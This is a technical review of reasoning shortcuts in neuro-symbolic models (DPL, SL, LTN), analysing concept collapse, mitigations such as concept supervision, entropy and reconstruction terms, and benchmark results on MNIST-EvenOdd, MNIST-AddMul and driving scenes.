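Results also depend on whether one scores single concepts or combinations. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a network that reads every MNIST-EvenOdd pair with sum 10 as (8, 2). Eight ordered pairs have this sum, so the collapse among them is 1 − 1/8 ≈ 0.88 for pairs. These pairs contain eight different digits, and the network uses two of them, so the collapse is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 for digits.

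For driving scenes, rsbench scores whole vectors of 21 concepts. Most of the two million possible vectors never occur, so $m$ is the number of vectors that appear in either the annotations or the predictions. With this definition, a model can be scored as collapsing concepts even when it merges none. For example, if the test scenes contain four vectors and a model maps them one to one to four others that never occur, its collapse is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A model that scattered its predictions over twelve wrong vectors would get a better score, 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

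### The 2024 baselines

Bortolotti and colleagues used these measures to compare DPL and LTN with three kinds of model that do not use the given rules. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts concepts, then computes the label from them with a learned linear layer. A plain neural network predicts the label directly from the image. The third is a small network on top of CLIP, a large image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

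A CBM needs some concept labels because otherwise nothing would tie its middle layer to the concepts. It was trained with 100 labelled examples on MNIST-EvenOdd (only of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9), 20 on Kand-Logic and about 700 on SDD-OIA. The other models were trained without concept labels. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
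|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DPL | 94 ± 4 | 6 ± 8 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| | LTN | 66 ± 10 | 5 ± 6 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| | CBM | 89 ± 13 | 44 ± 7 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| | Plain network | 57 ± 38 | 7 ± 3 | 0.29 ± 0.34 |
| | CLIP | 62 ± 14 | 4 ± 1 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | 87 ± 15 | 25 ± 9 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| | LTN | 77 ± 9 | 35 ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| | CBM | 36 ± 4 | 59 ± 1 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| | Plain network | 72 ± 8 | 33 ± 1 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
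| | CLIP | 99 ± 1 | 32 ± 1 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| SDD-OIA | DPL | 80 ± 1 | 49 ± 3 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| | LTN | 82 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| | CBM | 60 ± 12 | 61 ± 4 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
| | Plain network | 93 ± 18 | 44 ± 2 | 0.43 ± 0.28 |
| | CLIP | 90 ± 9 | 43 ± 4 | 0.23 ± 0.02 |

No model learns good concepts on any of the tasks, even when it predicts the labels well. The clearest case is DPL on MNIST-EvenOdd, with a label F1 of 94 and a concept F1 of 6.

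LTN's collapse of 0.70 on the same task corresponds to a model that uses three of the ten digits. Two of the 36 readings that fit the training sums use only three digits. One uses 2, 4 and 6, the other uses 3, 5 and 7, and both are wrong for every digit. Marconato and colleagues' 2023 confusion matrices for DPL and LTN without mitigation also show only three digits in use.

The CBM's score of 44 on MNIST-EvenOdd is roughly what a model would get if it read the four annotated digits correctly and the other six wrongly. A CBM has no rule of addition, so it can't use those four digits to work out the rest. On Kand-Logic it has the best concept scores in the table but the worst label scores, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a linear layer too simple for the rule.

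Some of these figures come from models trained with a mitigation, although the main text of the paper describes ordinary training on labels. According to the appendix, the loss included an entropy term for DPL and LTN on MNIST-EvenOdd and for LTN on Kand-Logic. This term, rather than fuzzy logic, probably explains why LTN has no collapse on Kand-Logic while DPL, trained without it, has a collapse of 0.69. Even with the term, LTN's concept F1 on Kand-Logic is only 35.

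Both models collapsed on MNIST-EvenOdd despite the entropy term. The appendix prints this term with the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the predictions less evenly spread. This is probably a misprint, given LTN's result on Kand-Logic.

### The ambulance test

On SDD-OIA, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the models under the ambulance's rules. Label F1 fell from 80 to 62 for DPL, from 82 to 72 for LTN, from 60 to 45 for the CBM, from 93 to 47 for the plain network, and from 90 to 81 for CLIP.

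For DPL and LTN, the drop is good evidence of bad concepts, because these models can combine their old concepts with the new rules. The other three have no explicit rules to replace, so their drops also depend on how often the old answer is wrong under the new rules. CLIP's small drop therefore doesn't show that it has learned better concepts.

Concept F1 is a poor guide to the size of the drop. DPL has a slightly higher concept F1 than LTN but loses 18 points, while LTN loses 10. Concept F1 is averaged over 21 concepts, so a solid lane line counts as much as a pedestrian, but the new rules depend on some concepts much more than on others. When it is known how the concepts will be reused, the scores for the relevant concepts or a test like this one are a better guide.

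### Reading concepts out of a plain network

Plain networks and CLIP have no concept outputs to score. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from them after training with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations $h$ for inputs that contain the concept from those for inputs that don't. The weights of this classifier define a direction $v$ in the space of activations. A concept counts as present in an input if moving the activations in that direction would raise the network's output $f$, that is, if

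$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \cdot v > 0.$$

The procedure can add its own errors because a linear boundary may not separate a concept in the activations. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can give misleading results even when the linear classifier does well on held-out data. The score also measures whether a concept increases the output, not whether the network has detected the concept.

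The paper is inconsistent about whether TCAV makes collapse look lower or higher. The main text says that noise from TCAV partly explains the low collapse of the plain network and CLIP, while the appendix says that TCAV can overestimate collapse and underestimate concept quality. Small differences between these two models and the other three are therefore not worth interpreting. TCAV also cannot be used without concept annotations.

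### Choosing hyperparameters without concept labels

Researchers must choose a mitigation's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the length of training and the weight of the added loss term, before they can score it. Most mitigations are meant to work without concept labels, but choosing hyperparameters by concept F1 on validation data requires them. Anyone with enough labels for that could also train on them.

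Marconato and colleagues therefore started from label F1 in 2023, although it cannot reveal a shortcut. For each mitigation they tried the weights 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. They selected first for the highest label F1 on the validation set and then for the lowest value of the mitigation's own loss term. (For SL, they looked for the best trade-off between the semantic loss and label prediction.)

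For combinations, the search kept the weights chosen for each mitigation alone and varied only a joint strength that scales them together. For example, if reconstruction worked best alone at 2 and the entropy term at 0.5, the combination would keep the ratio of 4 to 1. With three mitigations and six candidate values, this reduces the search from 6 · 6 · 6 = 216 settings to six for each learning rate.

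The protocol can penalise a mitigation that works. Suppose concept supervision gives a label F1 of 97 and a concept F1 of 95 at weight 5, but a label F1 of 98 and a concept F1 of 5 at weight 0.1. The first criterion picks the weight of 0.1 because its label F1 is higher, and the published results would show that concept supervision fails. A method that doesn't affect label F1 avoids this risk, whether or not it improves the concepts.

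Marconato and colleagues found that concept supervision interfered with LTN's training, so they set its weight to 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value in their grid. This low weight could explain a poor result for concept supervision in LTN. They mention the weight for concept supervision alone and with reconstruction, but not for the combinations that include the entropy term. If those combinations used a larger weight, part of their advantage would come from stronger concept supervision.

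The second criterion favours concept supervision. Its loss term measures whether the model classifies the annotated digits correctly, so choosing the lowest value selects directly for better concepts. The entropy and reconstruction terms don't show whether the concepts are correct, because neither can rule out the full swap.

Combinations could benefit or suffer from this. They get a second round of tuning, but the weights that suit each mitigation alone may not suit them together. Marconato and colleagues also warn in their 2026 overview that combined losses can be hard to optimise and may need careful tuning. A combination that performed poorly in the 2023 results may therefore just have had the wrong ratio of weights.

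Marconato and colleagues also used label F1 to choose which runs to show in the confusion matrices of their 2023 appendix, selecting those with the highest scores. The matrix for DPL with concept supervision and the entropy term shows a model that misreads the 7, but they note that other runs of the same method recovered every digit.

Later papers handle parts of this differently. For rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues selected settings by macro F1 on a validation set, presumably for the labels. They trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best validation F1, so the stopping point depended on the same score. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* instead fixes training at 60 epochs for MNIST-Half and 30 for its other tasks. This keeps label F1 from deciding when to stop, but it can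 disadvantage methods that learn slowly.

Prototype-based methods assume that a few concept labels exist. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a handful of labelled examples, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a single labelled image per digit. Labels this scarce could also help select models. On MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, a few labelled 4s and 9s would be enough to identify which of the 36 maps a model has learned. These images would have to differ from those used in training, because a model can fit its own prototypes and still misread other images.

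### Checking whether separately trained models agree

One check needs no concept labels at all. The 2026 overview suggests training several models to high label accuracy and comparing their concepts. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that reach the optimum must predict the same concepts, so disagreement between them is a sign of shortcuts. (Ensemble methods build on the same idea.)

The overview measures disagreement by averaging the concept predictions of $r$ models and taking the entropy of the result:

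$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\right).$$

If one model is certain that an image shows a 4 and another is certain that it shows a 9, their average prediction gives each digit a probability of one half, and its entropy is one bit. If both are certain of the 4, the entropy is zero. Two models that are each evenly undecided between 4 and 9 also give one bit, so the entropy of the individual models is worth checking too.

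Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several models can learn the same shortcut. For example, MNIST-EvenOdd has two readings that use only three digits. If two runs learn different ones, they disagree about all ten digits and the check exposes the problem, but if both learn the same one, they agree while getting every digit wrong.

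## Testing one mitigation at a time

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DPL, SL and LTN on XOR, MNIST-Addition, MNIST-EvenOdd and MNIST-AddMul, the four tasks whose shortcuts one can count by hand. Disentanglement and multi-task learning had the effects predicted from those counts, but concept supervision was less effective than predicted. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for two digits should have been enough for the models to learn all ten correctly, but they learned at most those two.

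### Disentanglement on complete data

XOR and MNIST-Addition are easy enough that networks often fit the labels almost perfectly. For each framework, Marconato and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds until 30 reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of those 30 had learned a shortcut. They did this once with a network that takes in the whole input and once with a disentangled one.

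| Near-optimal models with a shortcut | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, whole input | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST-Addition, whole input | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| MNIST-Addition, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No whole number of models out of 30 gives 82.9%. It would fit 29 out of 35, so SL may have had a few extra runs.)

The zeros are expected from the counts. The figures for MNIST-Addition without disentanglement are more surprising. About $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps fit the labels, so a random choice among them would almost certainly miss the intended one, yet one DPL model in 30 learned it, as did about one SL model in six. Training is clearly not equivalent to a random choice, and its bias helps a little on this task.

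The disentangled XOR model has only one weight and one bias, which it applies to each bit in turn. If each bit had its own weight and bias, the model could flip any two bits without changing the parity, and three shortcuts would remain.

On MNIST-Addition, separate readers for the two digits are enough to rule out reasoning shortcuts. If the left reader adds $k$ to every digit, the right reader must subtract $k$ from every digit to keep the sums correct, and only $k = 0$ keeps all the readings between 0 and 9. "Disentanglement" can mean either reading each input separately or also using the same reader for all of them, and on some tasks only the second, stronger restriction works.

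### Why MNIST-EvenOdd training ends at three digits

Every model in the MNIST-EvenOdd experiments is disentangled, and the shortcuts occur again. The table lists the concept F1 over ten runs and the number of maps that should remain after each mitigation.

| Added mitigation | Maps left | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Reconstruction (R) | 4 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
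| Entropy term (H) | 2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 53.9 ± 0.7 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 (C) | 1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 6.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |

The result in the first row is worse than chance. Of the 36 maps, 11 get at least the even digits or the odd digits right. Choosing a map at random would produce one of these 11 in almost a third of runs, but none of the 30 runs produced one.

The training sums suggest a reason. An untrained network gives every reading roughly the same probability, so its first updates for a digit depend only on the sums in which that digit appears:

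| Digits | Sums they appear in | Reading in the three-digit map |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2, 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 1, 6 | 6 and 10 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 8, 9 | 10 and 12 | 6 |

The digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 all get the same early push towards high values, although the 3 and the 4 are low. Only one of the 36 maps, the one in the last column, gives the same reading to all digits that share the same sums. It uses only 2, 4 and 6 and misreads every digit. This fits the confusion matrices for DPL and LTN without mitigation, in which the models use only three digits. It also fits the remark by Marconato and colleagues in the 2026 overview that models in practice often use only a few combinations of concepts. The 2023 experiments did not test this explanation directly, but changing which digits share their sums would be an easy way to do so.

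### Two labelled digits that should have been enough

With the 4 and the 9 fixed, only the intended map fits all the training sums, so a fully trained model should have a concept F1 of 100. The highest concept F1 is 21.5, achieved by SL.

The confusion matrices in the 2023 appendix show that each framework fails differently when only the 4 and the 9 are annotated. SL reads those two digits correctly but still misreads others. Its concept F1 is close to 20, the score that two perfect digits out of ten would give. DPL misreads even the annotated digits, and LTN still predicts only three digits.

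Strictly speaking, these are not reasoning shortcuts. If SL classifies the 4 correctly, then 4+6 = 10 requires it to classify the 6 correctly too, and so on through the other even digits. Its concepts therefore contradict the training sums. This is possible because SL predicts labels with a separate layer. The rules and annotations together left no ambiguity, so the problem must come from the training.

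For DPL, a short calculation shows how a network can get stuck. Suppose it has settled on the three-digit map, which reads 4 as 6, 6 as 4 and 8 as 6, and suppose every 4 in the training set has a concept label. Now let the network move a share $t$ of its probability for a 4 from "6" to "4" and change nothing else. The correct sums for 4+6 and 4+8 then have probability $1 - t$, and the loss for each of these pairs is

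$$-\log(1-t) - \lambda \log t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the concept supervision. The loss is lowest at

$$t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a weight of 0.1, the correct reading gets only 9% of the probability, so the network still classifies the 4 as a 6. With a weight of 1, the correct reading gets half.

The network also has to change how it reads the other even digits. If it starts to read the 6 as a 6, it does better on 4+6 but worse on 0+6, because it still reads the 0 as a 2. The gain outweighs the harm only when $t$ is above 2/3, which requires a weight above 2. The same condition holds for the 8. Of the six weights in the 2023 search, only 5 and 10 are large enough, and selecting first by label F1 doesn't particularly favor them. LTN's weight was only 0.01, though the threshold doesn't carry over exactly because LTN has a different loss.

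The calculation assumes that the network has already settled on the wrong map. Annotations present from the first update might lead it to a different one, and a real network can change several readings at once. But DPL's failure on the annotated digits is hard to explain unless the concept supervision was too weak, so the result is poor evidence that two labelled digits are too few. A run with the weight fixed at 10 would be more informative.

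### Reconstruction and the entropy term

Reconstruction should leave four maps on MNIST-EvenOdd. One is the intended map, and another gets only the odd digits right and would score 50. The other two misread every digit and score 0. One of these is the full swap (0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on). The other reads the even digits as the full swap does but reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. All three frameworks scored about 0, so their runs must have either ended at a map that misreads every digit or failed to reach the optimum.

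For DPL and LTN it was probably the latter. Marconato and colleagues found that reconstruction interfered with the ordinary learning objective in both, and label F1 also fell. SL's label F1 stayed above 99. Its concepts may follow the full swap or the other map that gets every digit wrong, or its label layer may have learned to compensate for bad concepts.

The set-up makes interference quite likely. A pair of digits has 28 · 56 = 1,568 pixels, so unless the implementation averages over them, the reconstruction loss adds up 1,568 terms while the label contributes one. Of the decoder's 40 inputs, 20 are the readings of the two digits and the other 20 are the style code, which is more than enough to record which digits are in the picture. The prediction of four maps assumes that the style code carries no such information, but nothing in the loss prevents it from doing so.

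Reconstruction also fails on XOR, where the input is just three bits, so images can't fully explain the failure. In an earlier paper from March 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that DPL with a reconstruction term still learned a shortcut on XOR. This is expected from the count, since 575 of the 576 maps that remain possible under perfect reconstruction are shortcuts.

The entropy term should leave two maps tied, the intended one and the full swap. DPL trained with this term predicted the labels well (a label F1 of 98), but its concept F1 was about 0 in all ten runs. If each run were equally likely to end at either map, the chance of ten swaps would be 1 in 1,024. So either training is more likely to reach the swap, or the runs ended at other maps that the entropy term penalises only slightly.

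LTN's concept F1 of 53.9 is the only score in the table that looks like real progress. Every shortcut on this task misreads all the even digits or all the odd ones, so its concept F1 can't be above 50. The ten runs also differed by less than a point, which rules out a mixture of perfect and failed runs. LTN's learned concepts must therefore fall outside the set of 36 maps. The appendix supports this, as the confusion matrix leans towards the correct digits but gets several wrong, and the model no longer fits the sums properly. The entropy term improved LTN's concepts but worsened its fit to the labels.

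### Multi-task learning on MNIST-AddMul

On the three digit pairs of MNIST-AddMul, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3), the models again used a disentangled extractor. These are the concept F1 scores over ten runs:

| Task | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Product only | 37.6 ± 0.2 | 76.1 ± 11.7 | 78.1 ± 0.4 |
| Sum and product | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 98.3 ± 0.2 |

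All three frameworks fell into the one shortcut that the sums allow. Since only two maps fit, a coin flip would have done better.

The products do not determine how the 2 is read, and in the confusion matrices for SL and LTN the 2 is always wrong. Three correct digits out of four would give a score of 75, close to what both achieved. DPL's matrix shows only the 0 correct, as one would expect if it also swapped the 1 and the 3. That would give a score of 25, but DPL averaged 37.6, so some readings of another digit were probably correct.

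Training on both tasks works because a sum and a product together determine two numbers up to their order. The model learns from (0,1) that these two images show a 0 and a 1, but not which is which. It learns the same about a 0 and a 2 from (0,2). The digit in both pairs must be the 0, which also identifies the 1 and the 2. The pair (1,3) then identifies the 3. The pairs must overlap for this to work, so it would not work for (4,5) and (3,2).

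A comparison constrains the model less than a product does, because many different readings can satisfy an inequality. In the 2026 overview's two-example task, adding "greater than" to the sum still leaves a shortcut. How much a comparison helps depends on the data. On MNIST-EvenOdd, asking whether the first digit is greater than the second would remove 34 of the 35 shortcuts. For the even digits, only the intended reading keeps 4 below 6. For the odd digits, one wrong reading remains, which turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 and preserves every sum and the order within every training pair. The product would remove this shortcut too.

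On MNIST-AddMul, even "greater than" would be enough as a second task, because the only shortcut for the sums reverses the order of 0 and 1. A weak second task can therefore be enough, and a designer can check this by counting the remaining shortcuts before collecting any labels. The 2023 experiments tried only the combination of sum and product.

### Which mitigations have evidence on which tasks

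The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a table of which mitigations have worked where. "Yes" means that the mitigation prevents all shortcuts, "no" means that it doesn't, and a dash means that there is no evaluation. This is the table as of August 2026:

| Mitigation | MNIST addition tasks | Kandinsky patterns | CLEVR scenes | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | yes | yes | yes | no |
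| Knowledge editing | – | – | – | – |
| Multi-task learning | yes | – | – | – |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Abductive weak supervision | yes | – | – | no |
| Entropy term | – | – | – | no |
| Smoothing | – | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | yes | – | – | – |
| Contrastive learning | – | – | – | – |
| Disentanglement | – | no | – | – |

In the table, 26 of the 40 cells are empty, and the column for real driving scenes has no "yes". The first version, from October 2025, had eight rows. The later version adds rows for knowledge editing and prototypes but fills none of the empty cells in the original eight.

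The first column is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiments, which share several authors with the overview. Reconstruction gets a "yes" even though its concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd was about 0 in every framework, and the overview itself describes an addition shortcut that reconstruction can't remove. The "yes" is best read as "helped on some version of the task". Two of the dashes are also wrong. The entropy term was tested on MNIST-EvenOdd, with ten runs per framework, and didn't prevent the shortcuts. Disentanglement removed every shortcut on MNIST-Addition but left many on MNIST-EvenOdd, so neither "yes" nor "no" would describe its results. Filling these two cells leaves 24 empty.

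The claim that concept supervision works on its own is easier to defend. If all ten digits are labelled and the model uses the same network to read every digit, no reasoning shortcut remains. The 2023 experiment in which concept supervision failed used labels for only two digits and may have given them too little weight.

The 2023 experiments didn't include five of the mitigations in the table: knowledge editing, prototypes, abductive weak supervision, smoothing and contrastive learning. Abductive weak supervision finds concept values that would explain the label under the rules, picks the ones closest to the network's current prediction and trains the network on them as if they were annotations. If the network reads a pair with sum 10 as (8,3), the method might train it on (8,2). A wrong reading that fits the sum can also become a training target, so the method isn't guaranteed to recover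 the true concepts.

Smoothing keeps the extractor from becoming too certain, for example by penalising very high activations. Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that it reduces the shortcut risk, which they define as the concept loss minus the label loss. However, this risk can fall even when the extractor still learns the wrong concepts. Suppose a digit reader for MNIST-EvenOdd follows the full swap, with 91% of its probability on the wrong digit and 1% on each of the other nine. Its concept loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$, whereas a completely certain reader with the same swap would have an infinite loss, yet both misread every digit. An equally smooth reader that puts 91% on the correct digits has exactly the same label loss as the swapped one, so smoothing does not favour the correct reader during training. Smoothing also makes the label predictions less certain, since both smooth readers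 give the correct sum a probability of only about 0.83.

Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same concepts to two altered copies of an image, such as a digit and a slightly rotated version of it, and different concepts to different images. Like reconstruction, it discourages the extractor from giving different digits the same concept. The overview describes it as much easier to optimise than reconstruction, so it would be a natural method to try on MNIST-EvenOdd, where reconstruction seems to have failed partly because it was hard to optimise.

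A contrastive loss that works perfectly should leave the same two maps as the entropy term, because the full swap also gives different digits different names. For each image, the usual version treats all the others in the batch as different, but in MNIST-EvenOdd about 11% of them show the same digit, so the loss would push those apart too.

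## Combining mitigations

On MNIST-EvenOdd, DPL's concept F1 stayed near 0 with either the entropy term (H) or concept labels for the 4 and the 9 (C) alone, but rose to 88 with both. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested every combination of these two mitigations and reconstruction (R), and *Right for the Right Reasons* repeated the comparison in 2025. The table gives the concept F1 from both studies, with standard deviations over ten runs.

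| Combination | DPL, 2023 | DPL, 2025 | SL, 2023 | SL, 2025 | LTN, 2023 | LTN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+H | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 9 ± 2 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 1 ± 0 | 38.1 ± 16.7 | 61 ± 10 |
| R+C | 1.9 ± 4.4 | 1 ± 0 | 61.5 ± 7.8 | 46 ± 7 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10 ± 0 |
| H+C | 88.0 ± 6.3 | 96 ± 6 | 41.5 ± 8.2 | 31 ± 7 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 98 ± 0 |
| R+H+C | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 98 ± 0 | 47.2 ± 9.8 | 35 ± 10 | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 95 ± 0 |

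DPL and LTN learn nearly all the digits whenever H and C are both present, and never otherwise. SL doesn't learn them with any combination, though it does best with R+C.

In the table in *Right for the Right Reasons*, DPL and LTN need only two mitigations (H+C) to match the paper's own prototype method. H+C scores 96 for DPL and 98 for LTN, and the prototypes score 96 and 95. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that both models need all three mitigations.

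### Effects that do not add up

If two mitigations acted independently, their gains would add up. For H and C, the departure from this is

$$F_{HC} - F_H - F_C + F_0,$$

where $F_0$ is the concept F1 without any mitigation. With the 2023 scores, this comes to 88 points for DPL, 45 for LTN and 20 for SL. For R and C it is 40 points for SL, but only 2 for DPL and 0 for LTN. A pair that works well in one framework can therefore be useless in another.

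Concept F1 could exaggerate these figures because it gives no credit for separating digits under the wrong names. Concept collapse measures separation regardless of the names. In the 2025 runs, DPL's collapse was 0.70 with either H or C alone and 0.03 with both, so neither mitigation separated the digits by itself.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The standard deviations describe how much single runs vary, and the average of ten runs is more certain than that. For the difference between two such averages, the standard error is

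$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. A difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence of a real effect. The next table gives the main changes in concept F1 with their standard errors.

| Framework | Change | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | add H to C | +87.9 ± 2.0 | +95 ± 1.9 |
| DPL | add R to H+C | +8.2 ± 2.0 | +2 ± 1.9 |
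| SL | add H to C | +20.0 ± 3.3 | +9 ± 2.2 |
| SL | add R to C | +40.0 ± 3.2 | +24 ± 2.2 |
| SL | add H to R+C | −14.3 ± 4.0 | −11 ± 3.9 |
| LTN | add C to H | +44.7 ± 0.2 | +43 ± 4.4 |
| LTN | add R to H | −15.8 ± 5.3 | +6 ± 5.4 |

The gains from combining H and C are far too large to be due to chance. But DPL's score of 1.9 with R+C is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and probably comes from one or two runs that got a few digits right.

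Reconstruction seems to make DPL more reliable once H and C are in place. The 2023 confusion matrix for H+C shows a model that misreads only the 7. Such a model scores 87 or 88, depending on the digit it reports instead, so the average run lost about one digit. This error isn't a reasoning shortcut, because a model that reads the 3 correctly and the 7 wrongly gets 3+7 wrong. Reconstruction can help with this kind of error. If the model reads the 7 as a 9, for example, 3+7 and 3+9 have the same reading, and the decoder cannot determine which pair to draw. Adding R cut the standard deviation from 6.3 to 0.2 in 2023 and from 6 to less than 1 in 2025. The gain in the average is less certain, since H+C already reached 96 in the 2025 runs.

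For SL, adding either R or H to C helps, but adding both helps less than adding R alone. R adds 40 points to C but only 6 ± 4 to H+C, and adding H to R+C lowers the score from 61.5 to 47.2. This drop is 3.6 standard errors in the 2023 study and 2.8 in the 2025 study, so it is probably real, at least for the weights those studies used.

The drop in LTN's concept F1 from 53.9 to 38.1 after adding R to H is much less certain. It is three standard errors in 2023, but the 2025 runs show a small rise. The 2023 drop also doesn't necessarily mean that training went worse. LTN fitted the sums poorly with H alone, whereas with R+H its label F1 is back up at 98, and its confusion matrix shows correct odd digits and a shortcut for the even ones. No shortcut on this task can score above 50, so a model that fits the sums better can have a lower concept F1.

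### Why H and C might need each other

A possible explanation, based on the list of 36 readings that fit the training sums, is that the entropy term favours the intended reading and the full swap equally, and a label for either the 4 or the 9 rules out the swap.

The digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 each appear in only one of the eight training sums, and the other six digits each appear in two, so even under the intended reading, some digits appear more often than others.

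| Reading of the ten digits | Entropy penalty (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| Intended reading, or full swap | 0.02 |
| Best shortcut that merges any digits | 0.07 |
| Shortcut that uses only 2, 4 and 6 | 0.58 |

The entropy term therefore strongly penalises the three-digit shortcut that DPL and LTN learn without mitigation, but only weakly penalises shortcuts that merge a single pair of digits. One of the two shortcuts that tie at 0.07 reads the odd digits correctly but reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4, respectively. This could be the one that LTN learned with R+H. A label for the 4 rules it out because it reads the 4 as an 8. So the labels choose between two perfect ties and also exclude near-ties that the entropy term barely penalises.

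LTN's results fit this explanation well. In the 2025 runs, H alone reduced its collapse to 0.08, so LTN used about nine of the ten digits. The labels then corrected the names.

However, this explanation is incomplete. The two labels already leave only the intended reading, so adding H would not help if training always reached an optimum. H must therefore help by affecting how training proceeds, which a list of optimal readings can't describe.

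The two-step explanation doesn't fit DPL either. With H alone, DPL's collapse was still 0.70 in the 2025 runs, meaning it never predicted seven of the ten digits. If H first separated the digits and C then named them, H alone should give a low collapse and a concept F1 of either 0 or 100.

A look at the gradient suggests why H alone can fail. Let $\bar p(c)$ be the average probability of the value $c$ over a batch of $N$ images. Up to a constant factor, the entropy of $\bar p$ changes with the prediction for a single image $x$ at the rate

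$$\frac{\partial H[\bar p]}{\partial p(c \mid x)} = -\frac{1 + \log \bar p(c)}{N}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so the entropy term favours rarely used values equally for every image and does not push the model to read a 3 differently from a 4. Early in training the sums don't either, since both digits appear in the same sums. The concept labels do push the model to read them differently, because they cover the 4 but not the 3.

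Once DPL has settled on the three-digit shortcut, though, the labels alone have to pull it away while training on the sums keeps it there. The entropy term penalizes that shortcut, so the network is less likely to settle on it before the labels have had an effect. This would explain why DPL needs both, but neither study tested it.

A simple experiment, labelling only the 4, could distinguish these explanations. If H rules out all merging, those labels should be enough for the model to identify all ten digits correctly. If labels are needed to tell digits apart during training, labelling only the 4 should help the even digits much more than the odd ones, since no training sum contains both an even and an odd digit.

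Neither account covers SL. With H+C, SL still uses only half of the digits (a collapse of 0.50 in the 2025 runs), and R+C does just as well, with a collapse of 0.47. Marconato and colleagues attribute the weak effect of mitigations on SL to its separate label layer.

The confusion matrix for SL with R+C shows four digits wrong and six right, which matches the average score of about 60. The unlabelled digits 1, 3, 6 and 8 each appear in a sum with a labelled digit, 4 or 9. The other unlabelled digits, 0, 2, 5 and 7, are connected to the 4 or the 9 only through an intermediate digit. If SL gets those four wrong, the labels helped only the unlabelled digits that share a sum with a labelled one. DPL's error with H+C, the 7, is also in this group. But these four digits are also the rarest in the training data, so distance from a label may not be the reason for the errors.

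### Goals that conflict

Some combinations cannot work well even in principle. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of smoothing, which keeps the extractor from becoming too certain. No model can fully satisfy both smoothing and concept supervision, which requires the extractor to reproduce the annotations with high certainty. The same is true of smoothing and reconstruction, which requires the concepts to carry as much information about the input as possible.

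The conflict is small if smoothing limits every reading to 91% on one digit and 1% on each of the other nine. Even a model that always favours the correct digit then has a concept loss of $-\log 0.91 \approx 0.09$ on each labelled image. Limiting the top probability to 50% raises the loss to 0.69.

Smoothing harms reconstruction more. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits of information, and a reading with the 91% limit can carry at most 2.6 bits. The decoder needs the rest from elsewhere, most obviously the style code. Smoothing would therefore encourage the network to store the digit's identity there, which would defeat the purpose of reconstruction.

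The entropy term looks similar to smoothing but behaves differently, because it applies to the average prediction over a batch. That entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H[\bar p] = I(C; X) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} H[p(C \mid x)].$$

The mutual information $I(C; X)$ measures how much the reading depends on the image, and the sum measures how uncertain the individual readings are. Smoothing increases only the uncertainty. The entropy term rewards an increase in either part, so a network can satisfy it by giving confident, varied readings or by giving uncertain readings for every image.

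Reconstruction also needs confident and varied readings, so in theory R and H should support each other, with R discouraging the network from satisfying H through uncertainty. The drop in SL's score when H is added to R+C needs another explanation.

H also conflicts with unevenly distributed concepts. The conflict is tiny on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the intended reading has a penalty of only 0.02. Concepts are far less balanced in BDD-OIA's driving scenes, and adding H to concept supervision there raised DPL's concept F1 by only about one point.

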